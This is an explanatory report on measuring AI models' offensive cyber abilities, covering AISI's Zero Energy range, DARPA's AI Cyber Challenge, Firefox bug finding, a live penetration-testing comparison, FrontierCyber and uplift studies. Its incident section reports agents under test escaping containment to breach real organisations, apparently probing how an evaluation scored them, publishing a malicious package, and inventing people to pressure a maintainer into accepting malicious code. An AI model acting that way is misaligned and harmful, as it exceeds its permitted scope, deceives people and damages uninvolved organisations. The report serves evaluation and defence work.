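AISI's ranges in the spring had no active defenders, few of the security tools that real companies use, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest of them.

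Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and NCSC helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which draws on AISI's technical report, says the network has three separately managed parts for general business, system administration and research. It also has a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that detects and blocks attacks).

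The most important difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a way into Zero Energy, so nobody knew whether it had a solution. The earlier ranges were all known to have one.

The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no network login. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network. To prove it had succeeded, it had to recover the scrambled version of the chief administrator's password that the system stores. It received no guidance beyond this goal.

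AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe the public versions.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Even if that run counts as a failure, the model succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs (92 per cent). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives a Wilson interval of about 76 to 100 per cent, so it is very probably reliable on this network, though it may not be perfect.

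GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so more than half of its runs would have fitted within the budget AISI allowed on The Last Ones. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five hours in that headline refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

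GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are informative because it had nearly completed The Last Ones in July. But AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

A moderate gain in reliability at every step could explain the change from no successes to all successes, because the steps' success rates multiply. But AISI's account of the runs suggests that the Astra models could also do something that earlier models could not. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before. An agent would need these skills much more on a network without a planted route than on The Last Ones, where it mainly has to recognise planted weaknesses.

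The result also surprised the people who built the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. They can't be used to rank developers either, because AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine nonetheless says the results show that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths.

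### Which way each caveat pushes

AISI lists many differences between Zero Energy and a real network. Some mean the result overstates what the models could do to a real company, and others mean the result understates it.

The result looks stronger than it should because no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out, although endpoint protection ran automatically. This matters more the longer an attack takes. Suppose defenders have a 5 per cent chance in each hour of noticing and expelling the intruder. An attack that takes t hours then escapes them with probability 0.95ᵗ, which is about 76 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 45 per cent for its median run and 11 per cent for GPT-6 Astra's median run.

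The 5 per cent figure is invented, and a good security team might react within minutes. Many organisations are much slower. The median intruder in 2024 went unnoticed for 11 days, far longer than a 15-hour attack. But an agent working quickly may be easier to notice than a careful human, and Zero Energy did not measure how noticeable these agents were.

Some missing protections also made the network easier to attack than a fully secured one. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in a separate, protected part of the computer. Intruders often use stolen login secrets to move between machines, so turning it off probably helped the agents, but only a rerun with it switched on could show how much. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, which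 is less of a distortion because many real companies are a few months behind.

A misconfigured router gave the models a head start by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models unintentionally began "from a position of assumed compromise". The Zero Energy results are therefore poor evidence that the models could get into such a network from outside. The mistake matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where agents also begin with access. To an agent, a faulty router looks like any other weakness, so using it is hardly the kind of cheating that AISI has found in all its cyber evaluations. In the next version, AISI will run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

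The absence of cloud services could have made Zero Energy's network easier or harder to attack than a real organisation's. All of its machines belonged to the company's own network, whereas most organisations now rely on outside providers for logins, storage and some security tools. An agent might find those services harder to attack, or might find mistakes in how an organisation set them up. In a separate exercise, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI used models to look for such mistakes in its own research platform.

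The network's small size gives the agent fewer ways in, but also less to search. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive, and none who might notice a machine behaving strangely. It also had none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in real companies and often make good targets. NCSC remarks that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones in that respect.

The goal was only to recover an administrator's password data, and doing so does not show that the agent could steal the research unnoticed, keep its access for months or do damage. An intruder with an administrator's rights has usually overcome the main technical obstacles to all three, so this limitation seems less serious than the lack of defenders.

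The test conditions held the models back in other ways. AISI had switched off internet access, which a real attacker's agent would have. It says that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve the results, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The Astra models already had a success rate of 100 per cent, but better elicitation might make their attack faster or cheaper, or help them succeed against a harder network. It could also enable GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed where it had failed.

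These caveats can't be combined into a corrected success rate, because AISI did not test their effects separately. Taken with the caveats, the results support the conclusion that the Astra models can take over a small Windows network if they start with a foothold and no one is watching. They can do this even when the network is better protected than usual and nobody has left them a route. Their performance from outside the network, or against people trying to stop them, remains untested.

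Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra appear to conflict with AISI's. Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. The simplest explanation is that the two organisations use the word differently. Zero Energy lacked recent updates and some standard Windows protections, so it was not hardened in the strict sense. A network also contains many machines and connections, any of which may have a weakness, while a single well-protected product may have none that the model can find.

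### Ranges with defenders

For some time, researchers have asked for tests with active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends them as a step beyond CTF tasks and passive vulnerable systems. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has endpoint protection but no real-time incident response.

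Tests with defenders need a baseline without them, and *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes two commercial training ranges that have one. The first represents a technology company, with about 20 machines in seven network sections. A single AI attacker with no opponent took it over in one session. The second is a military scenario with two organisations that run critical infrastructure. There the attacker needed several sessions, most of which achieved only a partial takeover.

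The company range was rather easy to attack because some of its equipment had preset passwords and several services shared passwords. Both ranges also contained malware and other traces of earlier intrusions. Such traces may well help an agent, since RAND saw an AI model save time and money by building on a different model's progress. Success on such a range is therefore weaker evidence that an agent could attack a clean network.

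In Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, an automated defender closed network ports and changed rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the configuration, and in several military configurations the defender stopped every attack. Alias Robotics develops this kind of software and produced the figures itself.

Even so, a drop of that size is plausible. An attack with many steps depends on what the agent learned earlier, and a defender who changes the network makes some of that knowledge wrong. But a defender can also stop an attack by breaking something the company needs. For example, closing the port through which the thirty-employee company's web server takes orders would block customers as well as the intruder. A fair test would have to measure both whether the attack failed and whether normal business could continue.

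Evasion, which means avoiding detection, is the skill that matters most against defenders, and it may also be improving more slowly than the others. In Irregular's isolated tasks, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100 per cent on network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent. On evasion, it scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. The two models differed sharply on Zero Energy, where no security team was watching, but the gap between them might be considerably smaller on a range with a security team.

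Testers can learn more about evasion by recording what defenders could have seen. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes an index that scores how far a model gets through an attack in a live Windows network. The index relies on network traffic, machine logs and intrusion-detection data instead of the model's own account. The same records would show when the first suspicious event occurred, and so how long a security team would have had to respond before the agent reached its goal.

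## Tests on real software and live systems

AISI assembled the Zero Energy network itself, although nobody planted a route into it. Other testers give agents software as its maker ships it, or a network that people are using. An agent that succeeds in these tests has found a weakness in something real organisations depend on. The tests are harder to score, though, partly because a claim to have "found" a flaw can mean several things.

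### When nobody planted the flaw

When testers plant a flaw in software, they know that an agent that finds nothing has missed it. If an agent finds nothing in real software, it may lack skill or there may be no flaw within its reach, and usually nobody can tell which.

Apparent successes are uncertain too, because models can describe convincing flaws that don't exist. A grading program rejects a wrong flag automatically, but a person has to check a report about real software. That person is usually a maintainer, someone who looks after the program, often without pay. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that prompting a model to find a "problem" in code takes little effort, while dealing with a plausible but wrong report is slow.

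In late 2025 the developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, stopped paying for reports of flaws. According to AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, the scheme had led to 81 discoveries in seven years, but low-quality AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the small team. But AISLE also says its own AI system found five genuine flaws in curl.

If maintainers take h hours to check each report and a share v of the reports are right, they spend an average of h/v hours per real flaw. At one hour per report, that is 1.25 hours if 80 per cent of the reports are right, and 20 hours if 5 per cent are. A test on real software therefore needs to count the agent's wrong claims as well as its right ones.

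A model's report of a vulnerability needs outside confirmation. An input that reliably crashes the program is better evidence than the model's description, and the evidence is better still if engineers who had no part in the test can reproduce the result. The strongest evidence is usually that the maintainers accept the report and change their program.

Finding and confirming a flaw is only the first step in an attack. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in the database program that the thirty-employee company uses. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes a set of tests on real systems, gives several reasons why the flaw may be of no use to an intruder. The faulty code may not run in the company's set-up, the intruder may have no way to send it the necessary input, or exploiting the flaw may not give the intruder anything they want.

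Even without these obstacles, someone has to build a reliable exploit. Mythos Preview did so for only 8 of the 18 Firefox fixes that Anthropic gave it. An intruder with a reliable exploit for the database would still have to get from there to the payroll.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Most combined language models with older bug-finding programs. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025, which ran for about 143 hours. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

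The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, most modelled on old ones, but the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. To prove that a flaw existed, a system submitted an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. It did not have to build an exploit, so the contest tested only the beginning of what an attacker does. A repair earned three to six points and a proof only one or two, because the organisers based the points on how much developer time each would save. They also deducted points for inaccurate submissions.

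DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent. The 43 repairs are 68 per cent of all the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those found, though DARPA gives 68 per cent as the share of identified flaws that were repaired. The average cost was about $152 per task.

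Language models don't deserve the credit for all 54, because ordinary fuzzing can find many of the same flaws. Fuzzing feeds a program masses of generated input until something breaks, and needs no language model. In *SoK*, a detailed study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that it caught 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which the researchers attribute largely to the language models. In 15 of those 22 cases, the system only had to examine a recent change to the code that it had been shown, which is much easier than searching a whole program.

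The final ranking is a weaker measure of skill. The winning team scored nearly 80 per cent more points than the runner-up, mostly because its system kept running while others broke down partway through. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reliable system using fairly standard methods could have finished in the top three.

The systems also found real flaws, although the counts differ. DARPA announced 18, with repairs for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with repairs for 12. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, lists 27 candidates and says that engineers at OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security reviews, replicated all of them. The three may have grouped related crashes differently or counted at different dates. OSTIF's replication matters more than the exact number because it means the reported flaws were real and not just plausible.

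One finalist, FuzzingBrain, has since run its system on other open-source software. The team reports that it found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that maintainers have so far confirmed 43 of the flaws (69 per cent) and repaired 36. Some of the unconfirmed flaws may still be waiting for a reply.

Repairs were harder to verify than flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general repair agents and had experts read every repair that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 38 per cent of one agent's repairs and 46 per cent of the other's. Some repairs stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours. Even the more accurate finalists got 16 to 21 per cent wrong. This puts defenders at a disadvantage because they need a correct repair that leaves the program working, while an attacker needs only the flaw.

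### Firefox and other open-source software

Browsers are a harder target than most of the software in the DARPA contest, because their makers and many outside researchers have spent years searching them for vulnerabilities. In spring 2026, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*.

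The confirmation is unusually good, since Mozilla maintains Firefox and changed the browser in response. But the 271 fixes are not evidence of 271 working exploits. A severity rating is a judgement of what a flaw might allow, and a careful maintainer fixes a suspicious memory error without waiting for proof that an attacker could use it.

Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The number of fixes depends on the model's skill, but also on how much of the code Mozilla searched and on the software it built around the model, so the rise from 22 to 271 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is twelve times as skilled. PPC Land reports that Mozilla's first trials, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced too many false reports to be practical. Later agents could run the browser and try to reproduce each suspected flaw, which let them discard most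 wrong guesses before a person saw them.

Mozilla also said it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. What was new was how many flaws the model found in a short time. This fits Rodriguez and colleagues' argument that AI will affect attacks mainly by making expert work cheaper. Here, though, the maintainer benefited first, because Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to the model.

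Smaller projects have no security team to sort through hundreds of reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme run in partnership with OpenAI. Specialists from Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, check the output of OpenAI's models before the maintainers see it and help write the repairs. In its first week the programme covered 19 projects and produced "hundreds of discovered bugs", 64 proposed code changes and 51 public reports. "Hundreds" is Trail of Bits' own count, and many of the flaws were still going through confidential disclosure. The number of the 64 changes that maintainers accepted would be more informative.

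### An exercise on AISI's own platform

Attackers can exploit mistakes people make when setting up a program, as well as flaws in the program itself. AISI had models look for such setup mistakes in a separate copy of its cloud platform, which had the same defences but no real data. Each attack started with an ordinary researcher's access.

AISI tried three methods over two weeks. Having a model read the platform's source code was the easiest to start and produced the most reports labelled high or critical. An experienced engineer found many of them overstated or impossible to exploit, so this method took the most human time. The other two methods, an agent acting alone and a security researcher directing a model, both uncovered a real mistake that nobody at AISI had noticed. The mistake led to a five-step attack that gave an ordinary user access to other users' data. One model found the attack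 for less than £150 in tokens.

The exercise also produced some evidence on detection, which most tests don't measure. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agent's activity, but a more advanced one identified some of it as abnormal, including repeated attempts to obtain login details. AISI did not test whether a security team would have reacted before the agent reached the data.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

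The most direct comparison with people took place on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for flaws in the network. They gave the same job to several existing agents and to ARTEMIS, their own new scaffold. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent assigns work to other agents, up to eight at a time in this study, and a separate component checks reports before submission.

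A simple count of flaws would have rewarded whoever collected the most trivial ones. The researchers therefore added up a score for each valid flaw:

score = D + E + W if the tester exploited the flaw

score = D − 0.2E + W if the tester only verified it

D is how hard the flaw was to detect, E is how hard it was to exploit, and W is a severity weight from 1 to 8. A tester who found the flaw but didn't exploit it lost all the credit for exploitation and a little more.

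| Tester | Reports | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, an older scaffold, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. That result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because the agent would still have been second if ranked only by severity, and third if ranked by technical difficulty or by the number of valid findings. The professional who came first had also studied the university's public systems before the official start. But the sample is too small for a statistical test, and the ten professionals together found 49 different flaws, while the agent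 found nine. University staff worked with the researchers to check the reports and had fixed every confirmed flaw before publication.

Lin and colleagues contrast a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 an hour for a professional, but the $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh and was wrong in nearly half its reports. The version that came second did as well as a good professional but cost about as much, at $59 an hour. Token prices and models have changed since 2025, and the comparison would probably favour the agent now.

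ARTEMIS made different mistakes from the professionals. It reported that it had logged in to a system when the website had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found behind a graphical control page. But it got into an old server that nobody else did, because the professionals gave up when their browsers would not open the server's page.

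When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it could carry out the attacks but had failed to recognise where to start, although the researchers tried each level of hint only once.

The study also casts doubt on isolated tasks for comparing scaffolds. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the live network, the same model scored almost three times as many points with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. Refusals also varied with the scaffold. Two others, Claude Code and MAPTA, found nothing because their models refused the task, but the same models did not refuse when run with ARTEMIS.

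The live systems were not fully defended. The university's technical staff knew about the test, watched it, and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The professionals had the same advantage, so the comparison between them and the agents is still fair, but the study cannot show how many of the testers, human or AI, would otherwise have been caught.

### FrontierCyber and GPT-6 Astra

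Searches for flaws in real software are difficult to compare. One team may search an easier program than another, and once the flaw is public, nobody can use it again to test discovery. FrontierCyber is Irregular's attempt to keep the real software while holding everything else constant. Each challenge has three fixed parts:

- the environment, such as a particular phone, database or router
- the objective, such as reading the phone's messages
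- the configuration, meaning the access, tools and budget the agent starts with

The agent has to find an existing flaw without being told where to look. The testers hide a string that only a successful attack would reveal, so a program can check for success even though nobody knew beforehand how to achieve it. They also look for partial progress, for example by installing an app with a unique name on a phone and restricting the agent to the browser. If the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably obtained information that should not be accessible from the browser.

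Some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, so solving a challenge does not always mean finding a zero-day. The set also changes as companies update their products. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the set and at about the same time.

In its September 2026 assessment, Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

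| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none | none |

The difficulty labels may be unreliable, because Irregular has to predict them from factors such as how closely people have already examined the code and how strong its protections are. Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Astra's result of 39 per cent on the Hard challenges therefore doesn't show that it solves tasks that are hard for a model. The improvement between the two models is much better supported, because both were tested on the same challenges.

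Sol solved no Elite challenges, which is informative but not conclusive. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the three lower groups must contain nearly 200 challenges, because Sol solved 34 in total and no more than about 17 per cent of any group. That leaves at most about 30 in the Elite group. A model with a 10 per cent chance on each of 30 challenges would fail all of them about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). Some of the failures may also have been unavoidable, since nobody knows whether the Elite challenges have solutions.

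Irregular describes three of Astra's discoveries in general terms. The model found a flaw in a widely used database system and built an exploit that let it run commands with the database server's rights. It also found a way for an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages when the app was allowed only to read them. Finally, it found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code and took control of the affected process. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines such a process, so a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

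Irregular carried out the assessment with OpenAI and is still disclosing the flaws to the products' makers. The findings therefore have less outside confirmation than those for Firefox, whose maintainer has already published its fixes.

Irregular does not define the "fully hardened targets" that Astra failed to break into. They are probably single products with their strongest protections switched on, since Irregular tries to keep those protections in place and counts them towards difficulty. AISI used "hardened" more loosely for Zero Energy, a whole network whose machines lacked some protections. The network result is more worrying for the thirty-person company, because an intruder could use the company's old passwords and careless settings without breaking a fully protected product.

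### Test runs that reached real organisations

In 2026, agents under test also attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part, although the tests were supposed to stay within systems the testers had chosen.

The largest incident was an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* confirmed that agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken in. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

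On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

In both cases, the safeguard known to have failed was the test's containment. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, and Anthropic had misconfigured its evaluations. The models' refusals and filters may also have been off. If so, the incidents show what the models can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

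AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block help with attacks, and given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers, though one recipient was suspicious and opened a file only in a secure environment. GitHub, the website where much of this happened, confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules. AISI says that in several cases the agents failed only because people were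 vigilant.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), 1 of the 35 with Sol (3 per cent) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These shares are not good estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules, although agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

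All three incidents are evidence of what agents can do to real targets, but none involved criminal use. Nobody told the agents to attack these organisations, and the testers supplied the models and paid for the computing. A success rate cannot be calculated from the incidents, because nobody has counted how many other organisations the agents tried and failed to break into.

The break-ins do show, though, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents can get past the defences their victims normally use, which simulations could not show. No tester had weakened those defences, but it is less clear how strong they were. A technology company like Hugging Face presumably has better security than the thirty-person company, but nobody has rated it on a scale that would allow a comparison with Zero Energy or Irregular's Elite challenges.

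## What a model adds for a human attacker

Most of the scores so far come from models working alone. A criminal who uses a model already has skills and tools, so the added risk to victims depends on how much more he achieves with the model than without it. Only a few studies have measured this difference for hacking. Others estimate it indirectly, from the cost of each stage of an attack or from experts' judgement of what a test score implies.

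### Why a model's score is not uplift

Suppose people succeed at a task in a share A of attempts with a model, and in a share B with the best other tools available. The uplift is A − B. The model's success rate when working alone is not part of this formula and can be a poor guide to uplift, as two invented cases show.

| Invented case | Model alone | Person without it (B) | Person with it (A) | Uplift |
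|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, fairly skilled person | 5% | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Strong model, task with a good free tool | 90% | 88% | 93% | 5 points |

When a person works with a model, the model often goes off course, but the person notices and redirects it. A better model adds little if a free program already exploits the flaw.

A high score does imply large uplift for complete beginners. Their B is near zero, and if an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time alone, they only have to start it and let it run. This argument matters more now that agents can finish long attacks. But it holds only for targets that resemble the test, and only if the beginner can get the model without its safeguards.

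### How an uplift study works

The direct way to measure uplift is to compare people who have the model with a control group that doesn't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this design a human uplift trial. Both groups need the same tasks, time and access to search engines and ordinary hacking tools. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, or the keener people may all end up in one group. They also need a measure of performance, such as the share of stages completed or the time each stage takes.

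*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that experts who probe a model for dangerous answers rarely report, for comparison, what a motivated person could have done with a web search.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares experts, novices without AI, models alone and novices with models, so readers can see both the models' own scores and the uplift they give novices. Results in biology vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial with 15 red teams that found no significant uplift, and a 2026 trial in which a model made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate. The trials used different models and tasks, and neither result can be applied to hacking.

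Trials that compare people working with and without a model need many participants. If 20 per cent of novices complete a task without the model and 40 per cent with it, a trial needs about 80 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Participants also know whether they have the model, which may affect how hard they try. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a small uplift study of people reproducing scientific results, acknowledges this problem. Its five participants were also among its authors.

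*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how a model changes people's behaviour instead of testing for significance. Such descriptions would help explain a result, but anyone deciding whether to release a model would still want to know roughly how large the effect is.

### Meta's study of 62 volunteers

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta tried to measure how much the open-weight model Llama 3 405B helps hackers by testing it with 62 of the company's employees (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). Half were experts in attacking systems, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no expertise in security.

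Each volunteer spent an hour on a challenge from the training site Hack The Box, using search engines but no model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, using the model as a chat assistant. The researchers recorded how many phases each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took.

| Group | Phases completed with the model | Time per phase with the model |
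|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

The differences in completion were not statistically significant, and no non-expert finished all the phases of either challenge. Wan and colleagues call the uplift negligible, but their data don't support a conclusion that firm. They say the study could detect only large effects because results varied so much between people. A real gain of 22 per cent for non-experts remains quite possible.

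Another weakness is that everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. Practice from the first hour could make the model look more helpful than it was. Some people may have been rushing to finish before a meeting, which would make it look less helpful. Giving half the volunteers the model in the first hour would have balanced out most of this.

The Llama 3 result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model gave advice in a chat window, while a current agent runs the commands itself.

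### Newer studies

Published trials of attackers using newer models are hard to find. In *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025), 30 first-year students with no experience of phishing or web programming did phishing tasks in a laboratory. Fifteen could use the internet but no AI, and the other fifteen could use only AI systems such as ChatGPT. The AI group completed 5.0 tasks an hour, 11.6 times the internet group's 0.43.

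That ratio is less impressive than it looks because it combines two other reported results, a completion rate five times as high and 57 per cent less time per task. The students also fitted the work around their courses, which makes an hourly rate hard to interpret. The figures measure how fast they finished but not whether their work would deceive anyone. A large uplift for beginners on such tasks is still plausible, since models are good at writing text and simple web pages.

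*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how AI help affects beginners' entry into penetration testing, rather than how well they perform. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues measured how much a model helps defenders. With its help, their 58 participants mistook fewer harmless emails for phishing and missed fewer intrusions. A trial of attackers alone would miss this benefit and could exaggerate the net effect of releasing a model.

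None of these studies compared how far people got through a realistic network with and without one of 2026's leading agents.

### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

With so few trials, researchers can instead ask where in an attack a model would save the attacker the most. Rodriguez and colleagues set out a method for this in their 2025 framework, which they compare to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a representative basket of goods, with types of attack in place of the goods.

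1. Choose the attacks. They began with over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, added incident reports and expert advice, and chose types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Find the bottlenecks. For each stage, they consider how much time, labour and expertise a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They look for difficult stages that a model could make much cheaper.
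3. Write tests for those stages. Together with outside organisations they produced 50 new challenges, none of them based on public ones. These include exploiting a flaw on one machine, getting through a simulated network and avoiding detection.
4. Run the tests and combine the savings into a score for the model.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the basket holds seven types of attack but describe only six: phishing, malware, overloading a service, intercepting communications, attacking a website's database, and zero-day attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, identify the seventh as cross-site scripting, which makes a website run an attacker's code in visitors' browsers.

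The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 6 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. However, a table in the same paper lists one hard challenge as solved in 10 per cent of attempts. The researchers concluded that AI gave attackers more speed and scale but no disruptive new abilities. That conclusion was reasonable for the model they tested, which is now well out of date.

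Gemini did best on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, solving 40 per cent of the challenges. It solved only about 6 per cent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. But some of the evasion challenges told the model how the detection worked, which real intruders often don't know. When it had to search a file system unnoticed, it succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts with that information and 5 per cent without it.

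The method has dated less than the results, but its last step is unfinished because the results section gives success rates and a heat map of possible savings, not hours or money saved. The recorded attempts also seem to come largely from Google's Gemini service, so they would leave out attackers' use of other companies' models.

### Cheap and expensive stages

A model can't save an attacker more time on a stage than the stage takes, so it makes sense to look for the longest stages. In an invented example, an attack on the thirty-employee company takes a skilled intruder 100 hours: 5 to find the target, 15 to get first access, 20 to gain privileges, 50 to move between machines and 10 to take the data. A model that did all the work of finding the target would save 5 hours, while one that made moving between machines five times faster would save 40.

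If a stage makes up a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, the total falls by

s(1 − 1/k)

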